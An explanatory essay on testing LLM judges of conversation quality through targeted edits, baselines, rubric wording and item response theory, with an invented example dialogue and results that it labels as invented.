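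Neither tool tests whether the right score fell, but Hu and colleagues did in the study that found models confusing criteria. They made 18 types of edit, each aimed at one quality, to summaries and other short texts, and had models score every version on all 11 criteria. Forty annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each edit should affect.

Spelling mistakes lowered GPT-3.5's average score for grammar by 3.65 points and its score for informativeness by only 0.61. A statement that contradicted the source text lowered the score for contradiction by 3.68 points, as it should have, but it also lowered fluency by 2.80 and every other score by at least 2.52. Checking only the contradiction score would have made this look like a success. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at changing the scores that should have changed, but worse at keeping the others steady. Both models are now old, but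 the design is still useful because it can show when a model responds to an edit by also changing scores the edit shouldn't affect.

### A crossed test for conversations

A test for conversation judges could combine Chen and colleagues' two kinds of edit with Hu and colleagues' full set of scores. This test is a proposal, and the dialogue and results below are invented.

On 3 March, the bereaved woman writes that she must fly the next day and is about to buy a second ticket because she thinks she can't change hers. The agent searches, finds a seat on the 10:15 flight on 4 March, and replies: "I'm so sorry about your father. You can change the ticket you have, so please don't buy another. The change costs $40, and there is a seat on the 10:15 flight on 4 March."

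Researchers make three versions of this reply, each with one edit.

| Edited quality | Original words | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | "I'm so sorry about your father." | "Thank you for your message today." |
| Planning | "so please don't buy another" | "as you already know" |
| Informational | "4 March" | "5 March" |

The emotional edit removes the acknowledgement of her grief without changing the reply's length. After the planning edit, the agent still tells her that she can change her ticket but assumes she already knew this, although she has just written the opposite. The informational edit makes the reply contradict the search result. For edits like this last one, researchers could use the checks in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which accept an edit only if it replaces a single value, adds and deletes nothing else, and stays close to the original length.

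The judge then scores all three qualities for the original and for each edited version. The judge needs to see the search result as well as the messages. Otherwise, 5 March looks as plausible as 4 March, and the test would repeat the problem of false success. Each score should come from a separate prompt to reduce the halo effect, although *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that some overlap between the scores remains. Each rubric should also state what to ignore. Under Chi and colleagues' rubric for emotional validation, for instance, raters consider only feelings, not the facts or who was right.

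Suppose the researchers do this for 200 conversations. The table shows the share of conversations in which each score falls after each edit. The last column is the share for the matching score minus the mean share for the other two.

| Edit | Emotional score falls | Planning score falls | Informational score falls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | **0.80** | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Planning | 0.35 | **0.40** | 0.30 | 0.075 |
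| Informational | 0.10 | 0.15 | **0.85** | 0.725 |

The emotional edit lowers the emotional score in 80% of cases and the other two scores in 30% and 10%, an average of 20%, so the difference is 0.60. The judge usually lowers the emotional score when an acknowledgement is missing and the informational score when a date is wrong. The planning edit lowers the planning score only slightly more often than the other two, with a difference of 0.075. If the three scores fell independently, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −0.01 to 0.16, so the judge may not separate planning from the other qualities at all.

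Each column shows which edits make a given score fall. The planning score falls after 40% of planning edits and 30% of emotional ones. A developer who trained a chatbot to raise this score would be rewarding sympathy almost as much as good planning. The multitrait-multimethod matrix could reveal the same overlap, but it would not show that a lack of sympathy causes the planning score to fall.

### People decide what each edit changed

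The judge may not be the cause of the weak results in the planning row. "As you already know" can sound curt to someone who didn't know, and then the emotional score should fall too. Before testing the judge, researchers should have people compare the versions on all three qualities, without telling them which version is the original. An edit belongs in the planning row only if most readers find the planning worse and the other two qualities unchanged. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a similar check, in which six graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals and rated factual consistency, coherence and overall quality separately on a five-point scale.

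A model should not decide whether an edit has made the intended change. In an early version of their test, Chen and colleagues required a model to confirm that each edit had widened the claim. It rejected all 12 of their verified edits to a claim's strength. Each time, it identified the change but judged that it did not matter. This filter would have kept only the edits that a model could already detect, making every judge look more sensitive than it was.

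Edits meant to be harmless need the same check. Chen and colleagues' model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is often observed", which seem empty but add a claim. In 67% of the 46 supposedly harmless pairs in the first batch, most readers thought that one of the two sentences overclaimed. A program that rejected such phrases reduced this to 11%. In conversation, padding such as "of course" in an agent's reply can also make the customer feel foolish for having asked.

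### A baseline and equally noticeable edits

Some scores fall even though the conversation has not got worse. To find out how often this happens, researchers should have the judge score unedited conversations repeatedly and also score versions with harmless edits, such as a different layout. They must use the same rule for what counts as a fall for both harmless and damaging edits.

Each score needs its own baseline. Suppose harmless edits lower the emotional and informational scores 10% of the time and the planning score 30% of the time. Subtracting these rates from the planning row leaves 0.25 for the emotional score, 0.10 for the planning score and 0.20 for the informational score. The planning score is then the least responsive to planning edits, though before the subtraction it appeared slightly more responsive than the others.

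The edits should also be about equally easy for people to notice. A wrong date contradicts a line in the search result, but a reader has to remember what the woman believes to notice the planning fault. If readers catch nearly all the wrong dates but only half the planning faults, the judge's 0.85 and 0.40 partly reflect how hard the edits are to notice. When Hassell and colleagues changed the model that wrote the edits, detection of damage shifted by 7.5 percentage points on average, while reactions to harmless edits shifted by 0.5 points.

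Matching edits for length doesn't make them equally noticeable. In Chen and colleagues' study, strengthening a quantifier changed a sentence's length by a median of 3.2% and removing a hedge changed it by 4.2%, yet judges reacted to the quantifier edit more than twice as often. Researchers need to measure noticeability directly, for example by giving each reader only one version and asking what is wrong with it.

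### Rubric wording

A judge may also detect bad planning in a reply but misinterpret the rubric. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how much a rubric's wording affects judges of emotional support conversations in Korean. They wrote 12 criteria, such as asking about the person's situation before giving advice. Each criterion had an affirmative version, a negated version with the same meaning, a version with a condition and an equivalent version with an exception, each in Korean and English. Six inexpensive models applied them to 60 translated conversations and 144 short constructed ones.

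Models from different providers agreed less with each other on Korean rubrics (kappa 0.687) than on English ones (0.745). The odds that two models disagreed were 5.6 times as high for negated, conditional and exception versions of the rubrics as for affirmative ones. A single model gave different verdicts on two versions of a rubric with the same meaning in 11% to 15% of cases. In one such case, the Korean rubric required that the counsellor not finish the final turn without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but still concluded that the counsellor had broken the rule.

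These results are good evidence that the models' verdicts are inconsistent, but they do not show which verdicts were right, because the study had no human labels. Claude drafted all the materials and nobody reviewed them before the experiment, so some pairs may differ in meaning more than Han and Kim intended. Random variation also explains part of the inconsistency, although five of the six models gave fairly stable verdicts when given the same request again.

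Judges can also react too little to a rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the conversations unchanged. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 17% did for replies by Gemma and 32% for replies by Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria. The researchers checked them by hand, but faulty reversals may still account for some of the failures.

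The crossed test should therefore use several wordings of each rubric, mostly affirmative ones. It could follow *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which uses four or five equivalent prompts for each quality, including the relevance and clarity of dialogue. If the planning row's difference stayed near 0.075 under every wording, the rubric would be an unlikely cause. If the difference ranged from −0.05 to 0.30, researchers would need to fix the rubric before drawing conclusions about the judge.

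### Separating difficulty from sensitivity

Even after careful matching, some edits will be harder to detect than others. Item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, can help with this. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply one of its models to judges:

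P(score is at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the underlying quality of a text, β_k is the quality at which a score of k or more has a 50% chance, and α is how sharply the scores respond to quality. Choi and colleagues estimated α and β separately for four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They kept each text's θ the same across the versions, so they could distinguish the effects of a prompt from differences in quality.

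They did not model edits to a conversation, but a simpler formula from the same family could do so:

P(the matching score falls) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − b)))

In this extension, t is the judge's sensitivity to one quality and b is the difficulty of the edit. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0 to both planning and information. If the date edits have a difficulty of −1.73 and the planning edits 0.41, the judge's scores will fall after 85% of the date edits and 40% of the planning edits. These are the shares in the invented table, so a judge could produce them while being equally sensitive to both qualities.

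Researchers can use human readers as the missing reference by setting the average reader's sensitivity to 0 for each quality and estimating the difficulty of the edits from how often readers detect them. If readers detect 40% of the planning edits, the judge's detection rate of 0.40 matches theirs. If they detect 85%, the difficulty is −1.73 and the judge's sensitivity to planning is −2.14, far below the average reader's. Good estimates would require many edits of varying difficulty, several judges, and an allowance for scores that fall after harmless edits.

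### What single edits miss

Some qualities appear only over many turns. In the counselling session that Meng and colleagues describe, the counsellor keeps approving the same breathing exercise, and each reply looks supportive when read alone. Changing one sentence can't create or remove that fault. Researchers could edit several turns, but a larger edit is harder to write and more likely to change other qualities. When Dev and colleagues had a model introduce violations into 16 agent transcripts, reviewers had to correct at least one message in 14 of them, partly because the model's safeguards interfered.

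Other edits change two qualities however they are worded. If the agent wrote "I'm so sorry about your mother", the reply would be both hurtful and factually wrong, so a judge would be right to lower both scores.

Han and Kim's constructed conversations suggest a partial solution for planning. In these, the supporter's words stay fixed and one sentence by the person seeking help changes. Similarly, the agent's reply could keep "as you already know" while the woman's message changed from "I know I can change my ticket, but I can't find the page" to "I can't change my ticket, so I'm about to buy another". The reply would be just as warm and contain the same facts, but it would suit only the woman who already knew she could change her ticket. It might still sound curt to the woman who didn't, so people would have to check these pairs as well.

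A judge can pass the test and still give the wrong scores. If an edit makes a reply worse and the judge lowers its score from 5 to 4 when experts would give it a 2, the judge has detected the change but is still far too lenient. The test compares two versions of one conversation, so passing it does not show that the judge can rank different conversations, which vary in length, topic and style.

The choice of edits also limits what we can conclude from a good result. A judge that measured empathy by counting apologies would get a perfect result in the emotional column above, because its emotional score would fall whenever an edit removed the apology and stay the same after the other two edits. To detect this flaw, the test would need emotional edits that leave the number of apologies unchanged, such as replacing "I'm so sorry about your father" with "I'm so sorry for the inconvenience".
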